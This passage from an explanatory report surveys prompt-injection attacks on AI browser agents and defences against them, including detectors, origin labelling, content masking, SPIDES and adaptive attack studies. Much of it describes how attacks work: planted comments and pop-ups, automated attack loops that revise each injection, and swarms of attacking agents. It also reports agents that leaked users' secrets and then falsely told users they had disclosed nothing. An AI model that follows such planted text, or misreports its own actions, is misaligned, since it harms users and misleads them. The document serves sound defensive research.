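Perplexity built BrowseSafe, a benchmark of 14,719 web pages, to test such detectors. In October 2026 it published a successor, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), with 38,675 pairs of pages. Each pair has a page with an attack and a copy without it. About 32,000 of the attacks came from real websites that a browser agent had visited over the previous year. The researchers left the attacks unchanged but replaced private details in the surrounding pages.

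Pairing the pages prevents a detector from scoring well just by recognising the type of site, as it could if all the attacked pages came from forums and all the clean ones from newspapers. Chen and colleagues used most of the pairs to train two small detectors, together called BrowseSafe-Guard, and kept 9,175 pairs for testing. They also tested general-purpose models that had received only written instructions for the task.

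The table gives some of the results. Exactly half of the test pages contain an attack, so the share of attacks each detector caught can be calculated from its published accuracy and false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Form of the page | Attacked pages caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML (the page's source code) | 98% | 1.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Plain text with simple formatting | 94% | 7.4% |
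| BrowseSafe-Guard | Outline made for screen readers | 92% | 5.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | 93% | 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | HTML | 98% | 21.0% |

The small detectors did very well, partly because they had trained on pages from the same collection. A page from a real website entered the benchmark only if it triggered one of the browser agent's existing filters and a panel of three AI models then judged it an attack. The test therefore left out attacks subtle enough to escape the filters, so the detection rates probably also overstate the detectors' ability.

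False alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests, because half of its pages carry attacks and almost no pages on the real web do. Suppose that 1 page in 100,000 carries one and that a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. For each attacked page,

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,999 ≈ 1,000

Even if the detector catches every attack, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. A user whose agent opens 50 pages a day would get a false alarm every other day and encounter a real attack about once every five and a half years. At the 5.8% rate in the table, that user would get nearly three false alarms a day.

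The true rates could be better, since the benchmark's clean pages are copies of suspicious ones, and ordinary pages may confuse a detector less often. But the filters that supplied the benchmark had a similar problem. They flagged about 1.09 million distinct pages, and the panel of models judged that only 5.3% contained an attack.

A vendor has to decide what happens after an alarm. Blocking the page interrupts a legitimate task, while asking the user for permission encourages them to approve whatever appears. Sending flagged pages to a second detector annoys users less. If the second detector also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would reduce the thousand false alarms to ten. But two language models will often flag the same innocent page, so the reduction would be smaller.

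Screening also slows the agent down if it has to wait for a result before reading each page. Chen and colleagues report that BrowseSafe-Guard is faster than the large models they tested. It is also cheaper, at about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large models.

They found that in 74% of the cases in which a model followed an attack while doing a task, the same model had recognised that attack when asked only to look for one. This suggests that a separate detector could stop some attacks that the agent itself would follow.

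OpenAI is less hopeful about detectors. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it says detectors usually miss fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the messages con artists send to people. An email asking for an employee's address might come from a colleague or a thief, and the text alone may not reveal which.

### Monitoring and rapid repair

Training and screening become outdated as attackers change their methods, so vendors also watch for new attacks and try to respond quickly. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes frequently updated automated systems that look for attacks in real time and block them. The company also pays outside researchers who report new attacks. When OpenAI sees an unfamiliar attack on its users, it can reproduce the technique, train the next agent on it and adjust its other safeguards.

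In BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues replayed real attacks now in circulation against seven agents, and the attacks achieved their goals on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks. But when a program could revise each attack after it failed, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, and 95% against Kimi K2, the least resistant. A vendor that stopped updating its defences could therefore lose most of their benefit as attackers adapted.

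Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, says the company is investing heavily to stay ahead of attackers. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido doubts this is enough. He told Nolan (2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*) that automated testing catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem, because it is still unclear what these agents are allowed to do and whom they should obey.

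LayerX's experiment gives some support to both men's views. Its web page still hijacked Atlas six months after OpenAI described its rapid repairs, but OpenAI was the only one of the six vendors reported to have fixed the problem. Hardening protects users only if the vendor keeps doing it, and a customer choosing between AI browsers has little way of knowing which vendors will.

### The trouble with comparing agents to scam victims

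The Decoder considers OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust and haste, which people can learn to guard against, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in a product. Ana can learn to distrust a strange email, but she can't retrain her agent, so only the vendor can fix the flaw. The Decoder warns that the comparison may shift responsibility onto users, or at least make it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

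OpenAI's advice to users partly supports this complaint. The company tells them to stay logged out when a task doesn't need their accounts, to give narrow instructions and to check carefully before approving important actions. The advice is sensible, but it makes customers do part of the work of containing a flaw they didn't create.

The objection is strong on responsibility but weaker on whether vendors can manage the risk. An attack that fails 999 times in 1,000 succeeds just as rarely whether it exploits a person or a product. OpenAI can also improve every customer's agent with a single update, while people have to learn about each new scam separately. But this uniformity also helps attackers, because an attack that works on one customer's agent can work on many others.

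OpenAI's best reply came in March 2026, in its post on designing agents to resist prompt injection. The post compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer trains the worker to spot dishonest customers but assumes that some will succeed anyway, so it also uses ordinary software to limit how much the worker can refund and to flag suspicious emails. OpenAI wants to treat its agents the same way. On this reading, the comparison with scams gives the vendor a reason to plan for deception but doesn't excuse the vendor when deception succeeds.

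This answers The Decoder fairly well, but only by conceding that hardening the model is not enough. OpenAI says most attempts to steal information from ChatGPT conversations fail because its training leads the model to refuse. For the rest, it has added Safe Url, a mechanism meant to detect when the agent is about to send an outside party something it learned in the conversation. The software then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and prompts the agent to try another way.

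## The case for limits that the model cannot override

The refund limit in OpenAI's customer service comparison holds even when a customer deceives the worker, because ordinary software enforces it. Some researchers would build most of an AI browser's security this way. They assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so they want ordinary code to set hard limits, which the model cannot override, on what the model may see, which actions it may take and where it may send data.

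A hard limit can work without recognising an attack. A detector must correctly classify a comment about pineapples as malicious or harmless, while a rule that no commenter's text may lead to a purchase applies equally to every comment, including one that uses a new trick. But the rule also applies to helpful comments, so it may stop things the user wanted. Most of the research in this area tries to keep the protection without losing too much of the agent's usefulness.

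### Taking things away from the agent

The simplest hard limits block the agent's access to something an attacker would want. A vendor can restrict access to files on the user's computer, as Perplexity did in Comet after Zenity's report. Users lose little, because an agent rarely needs to read their documents to book a hotel.

Keeping the agent logged out gives stronger protection but rules out more tasks. If Ana's agent has no supermarket cookie, the stranger's comment can spoil her shopping list but can't change her basket. The agent can still compare prices and look up opening hours. OpenAI advises users to stay logged out, but they have to remember to do it. A browser that withholds the cookies by default would enforce that advice. Even then, a hijacked agent could give Ana false information or leak whatever she had typed into her request.

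An isolated cloud browser runs on the vendor's servers, which keeps a hijacked agent away from the files and programs on the user's own computer. It doesn't protect accounts in the same way, because once Ana signs in to the supermarket there, the supermarket treats the browser's requests as hers. The same goes for the built-in browser in the ChatGPT app, which keeps its own logins. Still, a separate browser lets her sign in to one shop and nothing else, so a successful attack would reach one account instead of all of them.

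These measures are worth taking for anyone worried about AI browsers today. They help much less when a user wants an agent to handle email or banking, because those tasks need access to the accounts that the limits would block.

### Chrome's two checks

Google published a security design for Chrome's agent in December 2025. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main parts. A separate model, which never sees web content, vets each action. Chrome also limits the agent to data from sites relevant to the task, using lists that Google calls Agent Origin Sets. If a page contains a frame from an unrelated origin, such as an advertiser's, the browser hides the frame from the agent's model.

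The vetting model is a trained defence because its approvals depend on the model's judgement. Its isolation makes it much harder to attack, since a comment it never reads can't directly influence it. But it could still approve a harmful action that resembles the user's task, such as adding unwanted pineapples to a supermarket basket when the user has asked for groceries.

Once Chrome has a list of relevant sites, hiding frames from other sites is a hard limit. Writing code to make the list is harder, because nobody can predict every site that a search for a cheap hotel will need. If the list includes a site that it shouldn't, Chrome won't hide that site's frames.

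It's also unclear how widely the restriction applied at first. A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome could read a frame from another origin. The feature they tested may have worked differently from the published design, or Chrome may have classified their test frame as relevant.

One origin can also contain material from many people. The recipe site itself sends Ana's browser the stranger's comment, so the comment has the same origin as the recipe. Adverts can cause the same problem. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that when an outside company's script writes text directly into a page, the browser treats the text as the site's own, and it passes Chrome's check. Across 1,270 real web pages, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of such third-party elements to the site the user was visiting.

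### Asking before data moves between sites

Wang and colleagues designed SOPGuard to apply the same-origin policy to the agent as well as to scripts. Their tests on mock websites suggest that agents need it. Planted text led Atlas to copy private data from one site to another in 99 of 150 runs (a total summed from their published counts). In BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, data from an embedded frame ended up in the surrounding page in every run of one test, with no attacker involved.

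They added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, where it works in three steps.

1. When the agent reads a page, code labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new from that data, such as the average of several bank payments, the result inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, code compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, the browser pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

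SOPGuard prompts the user instead of blocking transfers because people often want to move data between sites, such as when sending a friend the details of an order. But it can't detect which transfers the user wants. If Ana's agent copied ingredients from the recipe site into the supermarket's search box, SOPGuard would prompt her about both the flour and the pineapples.

The second step is the difficult one because the agent may have read pages from ten sites before it writes a sentence, and ordinary code can't determine which of them the sentence draws on. Attaching all ten labels would be safe but cause many needless questions. SOPGuard therefore has the agent's own model identify the sources, so this step depends on the model's training even though it is part of a system of hard limits.

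The model identifies the origins of data fairly well. Wang and colleagues scored its answers by dividing the number of origins it named correctly by the number in either its list or the true one. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 scored at least 0.955 with data from up to ten origins, though a smaller model did less well. The researchers also wrote attacks meant to make the model name the wrong origin. The most effective attack raised the rate of illicit transfers only slightly and took many more attempts, but the researchers accept that stronger attacks may exist.

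In the original tests, SOPGuard reduced illicit transfers to zero. It made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer and had no measurable effect on how many the agent completed. The slowdown is small, but SOPGuard only monitors data moving between origins, so an attack that stays within one site doesn't trigger it.

### Hiding what strangers wrote

Untrusted Content Masking, a system from Nikolić and colleagues, replaces reviews, comments and other material that the site operator can't vouch for with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent still sees the menus, buttons and official product descriptions. Ana's agent would see the recipe's ingredients but only a placeholder for the stranger's comment, so it couldn't follow the instruction in that comment.

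Some tasks require reading what strangers wrote. For these, the agent can ask a second model, which reads one element hidden from the agent but can't click, type or open anything. Willison proposed the basic arrangement in 2023, with a model that can't act reading untrusted text so that the model that acts doesn't see it.

Nikolić and colleagues add a strict limit on the second model's answers. The agent must specify in advance whether the answer must be a yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from a fixed list, and code rejects anything else. If the agent asks whether a review is positive, an attacker who completely controls the second model can change the answer from no to yes, but can't send back a web address or a new instruction. The agent can ask at most five questions about each element, and each list can have at most ten options, so the agent can't easily reconstruct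 a hidden message letter by letter.

The researchers tested this masking with three models on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. The typical cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost without masking, though about 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter to read.

They also tested masking on GitLab, a real service for managing software projects. The fixed answer types hindered some tasks, because an agent limited to numbers and dates can't report which feature a user has requested. In such cases, the researchers let the agent request free text, provided the user approved the text before the agent read it. With that option, the agents completed as many tasks as unprotected ones. In a separate test, 17% of the attacks planted on GitLab succeeded against an unprotected agent, and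 none succeeded against one with masking.

An attacker can still cause trouble with a false answer of the right type. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't see the project names, so it asks the second model whether each one is "dotfiles". If an attacker's project gets the second model to answer yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project, even though it never received an instruction from the attacker.

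The damage is easier to limit for opinions and ratings. The second model reads each review separately, without memory of the others, so a planted review may be counted as positive but can't change how the others are counted. To change the overall result, an attacker would need to write a large share of the reviews, which is already a problem for people reading them.

### Tracking who wrote it and who may read it

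*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a project involving several Microsoft researchers, addresses the problems targeted by the other two systems. SOPGuard can miss attacks within a site, and masking doesn't stop the agent from sending private data to the wrong place.

Limiting the agent to actions that suit its task leaves a gap too. ceLLMate, for example, has site operators describe what each kind of request to their servers does. It then chooses a policy to suit the user's task and blocks requests that the policy doesn't allow. But it doesn't track what led the agent to make a permitted request. If the task is shopping, ceLLMate permits a request to add pineapples whether the idea came from Ana or a stranger.

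SPIDES gives every element of a page two labels. One marks the content as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the parties that may receive it. Site operators write these labels into their pages, and users keep a list of the sites whose operators they trust. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

SPIDES also keeps a pair of labels for the agent's context, which is everything the agent has read so far. The context starts out trusted and public. When the agent reads an element, the labels change as follows:

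context is trusted only if it was trusted before and the element is trusted

permitted readers = previous permitted readers ∩ the element's permitted readers

The symbol ∩ means the readers that appear in both lists, so the labels can become stricter but never looser. To avoid tightening them unnecessarily, SPIDES uses a placeholder to hide any element that would make them stricter. The agent can put the hidden content into a form without reading it, pass it to a second model that can't act, or ask to see it and accept the restrictions that follow.

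SPIDES can apply two tests before the agent acts. An action passes the trust test if the context and the material the agent is about to use contain nothing untrusted. It passes the reader test if the receiving site is allowed to read both.

Under SPIDES, clicking a button, opening an address or submitting a form on a trusted site must pass the trust test, because the user may have an account there. These actions need to pass only one of the two tests on an untrusted site, as does typing into a form on any site without submitting it. SPIDES asks the user to approve any action that fails. It never lets the agent run its own code on pages, because nobody can predict what the code will do.

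### Working through a shop page

Zverev and colleagues illustrate this with a page selling earbuds for £79. A customer review below the price contains an attacker's instruction to send an email to an outside address. The page also shows the user's saved card, which only the user and the shop may read.

At first the agent sees the product, the price and two placeholders. The placeholder it reads determines what it may do next. The table follows from the rules above.

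| What the agent has read | Click "buy" at the shop | Type the card details into the shop's form | Type the card details into another site's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The card only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The review only | Must ask | Allowed | Must ask |
| Both | Must ask | Allowed | Must ask |

When the agent reads the card details, the context's permitted readers narrow to the user and the shop, but the context stays trusted. The agent can still buy the earbuds. It can also type the card details into another site's form without asking the user, even though they are private. Zverev and colleagues allow this because nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, so they presume it is doing what the user asked.

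Once the agent reads the review, its context is untrusted. SPIDES must then get the user's approval before the agent clicks anything at the shop or sends the card details anywhere else. The agent can fill in the shop's form, because the shop is allowed to have the card details, but it can't submit the form without approval. The planted instruction to send an email also fails unless the user approves it, because sending the email means clicking a button on the user's email site.

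This resembles David C's rule that a model's privileges should match those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, but under SPIDES the agent loses its privileges only if it reads the text that the placeholder stands for. If Ana wants to know what the reviewers think, the second model can write her a summary that the agent never reads, so the agent can still buy the earbuds.

### How the three systems compare

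Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked mock websites with 470 pages to compare the systems. They wrote 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. They ran everything five times with each of five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The researchers assumed a worst-case attacker. For most attacks, as soon as a planted instruction reached the agent's model, they replaced the model's choice with the actions the attacker wanted. Those results therefore show how well the limits work when the model does not resist. In six attacks that used false data instead of instructions, the researchers let the models respond normally.

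The table gives the range across the five models. The figures for unprotected agents and the completion rates for SOPGuard and masking combine the published results for different kinds of attack and task.

| Protection | Attack scenarios in which the attacker succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58–91% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58–93% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 4.6–6.8% | 43–68% |
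| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

SOPGuard did badly partly because the test included many attacks it wasn't designed to stop. In one, a private message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The data never left the site, so SOPGuard did not prompt the user, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile but stopped it from clicking the save button.

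Masking stopped every planted instruction. It failed only against the six attacks that used false data, which succeeded in 43.3% to 63.3% of attempts. SPIDES stopped these attacks because it requires an agent that has read untrusted data, even a false number, to ask before doing anything important.

SPIDES lowered the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Terra completed from about 88% to 77%. It raised the share for Claude Opus 5.5 from 58% to 67%, because hiding login details from the model avoided some refusals by Anthropic's safety filters. An agent with SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an unprotected agent.

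The perfect security score is less surprising given that the researchers designed both SPIDES and the test, and gave SPIDES correct labels for every element. The score is good evidence that the rules work as intended when their assumptions hold. One assumption was that the user never approves an attack. Real users may start approving requests without reading them, because SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

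### Who will label the web?

The biggest practical problem is getting the labels right. Nikolić and colleagues found that when masking missed only the element containing the attack, the attack's success rate rose from zero to 6%, close to the 8% for an agent protected only by written warnings.

Zverev and colleagues think site operators could label the untrusted areas of their pages without much work. When they labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand, 15 to 30 rules were enough to cover all such areas on each site. About half of internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, so labelling a fairly small number of sites would cover much of what people do online. They compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers.

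Iqbal is more doubtful. Websites have been slow to adopt even well-established security measures, and operators often don't know everything that appears on their own pages. Outside companies supply material on 92% of pages, and a typical site in the top thousand uses material from 66 of them. These companies can bring in others and change the page after it loads.

A model could add the missing labels. Nikolić and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the structure of each page with all the text removed, so planted instructions couldn't influence it. The model missed none of the kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab (calculated from their published results). An attacker can still look for places where the model makes mistakes.

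Iqbal's own system, INTACT, avoids labels by recording which company's script created or changed each part of a page. It then shows the model one element at a time, so that text in an advert can't affect what the agent does with the checkout button. On 1,091 real pages with attacks added, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional agent. The attacks that got past INTACT's planning stage could go no further without the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

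However, INTACT trusts whatever comes from the site's own server, so it would treat a comment stored by the recipe site as the site's own content. Showing the model each element separately should still limit what the comment could do.

All of these systems also assume that the site operator is honest. A shop that wants agents to choose its most expensive earbuds can put an instruction in its own product description and label it trusted, instead of hiding one in a review. SPIDES also requires users to keep the list of trusted sites accurate. If Ana leaves her bank off the list, SPIDES treats her balance as public. If she adds a dishonest site, its operator can label anything as trusted.

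SPIDES also has technical gaps. It treats each site as a single reader, so it can't always distinguish a friend from an attacker on the same messaging service. It works with a text outline of the page and doesn't handle screenshots, which Copilot and OpenAI's agents use. Masking does work with screenshots because it hides the text before the browser displays the page.

No shipping browser appears to use trust labels of this kind. Chrome's restrictions come closest, but they work by origin. Zverev and colleagues describe most defences now in use as probabilistic, because they reduce the chance of a successful attack without ruling it out, and name no commercial product that reads such labels. Nikolić and colleagues hope that standards bodies will take up the idea. Until a major browser reads the labels, site operators have little reason to add them.

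### Leaks without an attack

Even perfect labels may not stop an agent from revealing private information through its choices. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents on pages that contained no attack.

In one example, a user asks the agent to check their role in a trade union and not to disclose personal details to other websites. The user then asks it to register them for a community event. The event's website offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without one. All the options work equally well. If the agent chooses the union, the event's operator learns that the user is probably a member. Agents that had read the membership record chose the union in 90.3% of sessions.

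Shahriar and colleagues built 100 tasks of this kind and ran them with six models. The agent held a secret in 7,630 sessions and revealed it through its choice in 61.1% of them. To check that the agents weren't just choosing popular options, the researchers varied the secret and shuffled the order of the choices. When the secret matched a different option, agents picked a given option in only 1.2% of sessions.

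Telling the agents to protect the information helped little. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it wouldn't share what it had learned, but it still revealed the secret in 56.7% of them. After 34.5% of all leaks, the agent told the user it hadn't disclosed any personal details.

Agents often revealed a user's occupation or subscription plan but rarely the user's bank. They leaked a secret less often when the first task didn't depend on it, mostly because they were less likely to write it in their notes.

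The same-origin policy can't prevent these leaks. SOPGuard can't either, because it checks the text an agent types, and here the agent only clicks a link. Masking hides what strangers wrote, so it wouldn't hide the union's own membership record.

Judging by its rules, SPIDES might help in some cases, though Zverev and colleagues didn't test it on this problem. If the second model read the membership record and reported the answer directly to the user, the agent would never learn the secret. But if the agent read the record and the event's website was on the user's trusted list, SPIDES would allow the revealing click, because nothing untrusted had influenced the agent. On an unlisted site, SPIDES would ask for approval whichever option the agent chose, so the user couldn't tell from the request which choice revealed the secret.

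Shahriar and colleagues suggest that agents should carry less information from one task to the next. A browser could enforce this by clearing the agent's context whenever the user starts a new task. That would have kept the event's operator from learning about the union membership, but it would stop the agent from using earlier results when the user wanted it to. The researchers tested simple mock websites and agents that kept their full history, so the leak rate may differ in commercial browsers.

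## Whether trained defences hold against attackers who adapt

The strongest attackers researchers have built still defeat trained defences, but the best models take far more effort to beat than those of 2025. Vendors accept that some attacks will succeed, so their case rests on attacks becoming harder.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed set of known attacks against it and count how many succeed. Researchers can repeat this test with little effort and use it to compare models. But the people who wrote those attacks usually knew nothing about the defence, and a real attacker who fails can try something else. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and revises the attack until it works.

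*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences dealt with prompt injection, and a few were designed to stop users from talking a model out of its safety rules. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

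The automated attacks used a program that generated injections, ran them against the defended model, scored the results and used the best to write the next batch. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, let through 2% of attacks in a fixed test and 96% in the adaptive one. For two defences that rely on the wording or layout of the prompt, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71%. The attacking program received each detector's confidence score, so even failed attempts helped it improve. A criminal wouldn't always get such detailed feedback.

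Fixed tests can also make the weaker defence look stronger. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of training a small model to ignore injected instructions. On one fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the first version and 29.6% against the second. When the researchers trained an attacker against each version, the success rates were 57.4% and 37.0%. They tested single exchanges, not agents at work, but a vendor relying on fixed tests could similarly release the less secure of two agents.

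Nasr and colleagues' results don't refute the vendors' argument about cost. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, however hard that was. They also criticise training on attacks prepared in advance, and say that training works better when the attacks keep improving along with the model. OpenAI's GPT-Red works this way, so the study's worst results apply mainly to an older method.

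### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here (1 − *p*) is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts fail. At 1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so a vendor could report 1% and a critic 63% for the same agent.

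Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose half the scenarios are impossible to break and attempts in the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of them.

Published results for Anthropic's models follow this pattern. The table compares them with the formula's predictions from the success rate for one attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the last two rows from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

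| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from a test in which the model operated a graphical interface, and the others come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, so the rows don't show a steady improvement from one model to the next. With safeguards on, the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence of security in another.

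Attacks can also become more effective as the attacker learns. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that sent a chatbot ten messages per round, trying to extract secrets from its instructions. Every defence that relied on a model eventually failed, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. Each had leaked little before failing suddenly. A tester who stopped after 25 rounds would have seen only partial leaks. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences, and they tested a chatbot instead of a browser, but their results are a good reason not to extrapolate from a short test.

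A criminal may be able to make most of these attempts in private by subscribing to the AI browser and practising on their own account. They would then need to plant only the successful version where other customers' agents will read it. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks also work on models other than the one they were written for. The success rate over many attempts is therefore the better guide to what a skilled criminal could do. A vendor might notice someone practising, which is one reason to keep monitoring after release.

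### Have human attackers run out of ideas?

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. In an early one, attackers beat all 50 agents, which came from ten AI developers, and caused about one rule violation for every 25 chats. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a later competition on instructions hidden in material such as emails and documents. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in the United States and Britain took part in the work. Contestants again found ways past leading models. The competition also examined whether attacks went undetected. Gray Swan considers undetected attacks especially worrying because users can't protect themselves from an attack they can't see.

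Newer models do much better against the attacks from that competition. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, reports that those attacks now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. It suggests that human red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, may have little more to reveal about these models.

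The figure may make the models look more secure than they are, because it comes from attacks that people had developed against other models. That makes it closer to a fixed test than an adaptive one. The same people might do better if they could study the new models and try again. In a competition in Nasr and colleagues' study, more than 500 participants collectively beat every one of a selected group of scenarios, while an automated search beat 69% of them.

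### A swarm of attackers

Kurakin and colleagues doubted that the low scores meant the problem was solved, so they built a stronger automated attacker. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools for a user and the attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to get the agent to enter made-up readings in a health tracker. The attacker can add text only to the last result the agent receives before replying to the user.

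Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario, in eight teams of two. Each agent could test 20 injections, for a maximum of 320 per scenario. The agents shared notes, looked at one another's best attempts and started with strategies that had worked on an older version of Gemini. They received partial credit for coming close. To succeed, they had to make the target agent choose the right tool and fill in the details almost exactly as required.

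The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt, when the attacking agents all ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
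| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the hardest to beat, but its results got worse faster than the formula would predict. The swarm broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 attempts. At the same rate per attempt, it would have broken about 26 by the end, but it broke 34. With only 100 scenarios, some of the difference could be luck. Still, Argon's results show no sign of the levelling off in the Claude results, and the swarm might have broken many more scenarios with a larger budget.

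The swarm was also more effective when it could reuse strategies that had worked. In one experiment, it started without any strategies. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios when the swarm couldn't save successful strategies for later scenarios, and in 5% when it could.

Weaker attackers rarely succeeded, which should give vendors some comfort. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 97% to 100% of scenarios within 150 attempts when the swarm ran on older Gemini models or on the three models from other companies in the table. Anyone can download those three models, so they are a reasonable guide to what a criminal could use without a vendor's permission. Google also ran its own models without the safety classifiers that might stop a customer from using them this way. For now, vendors may be able to keep the most capable attackers largely to themselves, but that advantage will shrink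 if downloadable models catch up.

The study also supports OpenAI's practice of hiding its agents' reasoning. When a swarm running on Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Gemini 4 Argon's private reasoning, the share of scenarios in which Argon withstood up to 150 attempts fell from 100% to 92%.

These figures don't estimate how often criminals could hijack Chrome. The agents used simple tools and didn't browse the web, and Google switched off the defences that normally surround its models. The attacker's goals were also harmless, and a model that enters a false pulse reading might still refuse to email someone's bank statements to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues chose these goals to measure whether a model follows instructions only from the right source, separately from whether it recognises obvious harm. This was sensible because an attacker can combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful result.

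In a smaller experiment that was closer to normal use, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service with the surrounding defences on. They used scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark whose attacks have openly malicious goals. A swarm running on GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%) within 25 attempts. In the main test, the same attacker and model were used, and the swarm broke about 89% of scenarios within 150 attempts. The defences probably explain some of the difference, but the goals and the number of attempts also changed, so it's impossible to say how much.

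### Pop-ups that fool web agents

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on web pages in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, which also appeared in November, puts pop-ups on copies of pages from ten real websites. The pop-ups look like ordinary notices, such as requests to sign in, but their buttons lead to a page or file the attacker controls. The address doesn't appear on the screen, so a defence that examines only screenshots can't detect where a button leads.

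The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent typed something into the attacker's login page, granted a permission or downloaded the file. An attacking model could revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using information about the defence and feedback from each attempt. Attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs across 21 combinations of agent and defence.

Adaptation contributed little to this result. The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and with no defence the original pop-ups succeeded in 89% to 92% of runs. Most of the defences barely lowered that rate, so the attacker had little to gain by adapting.

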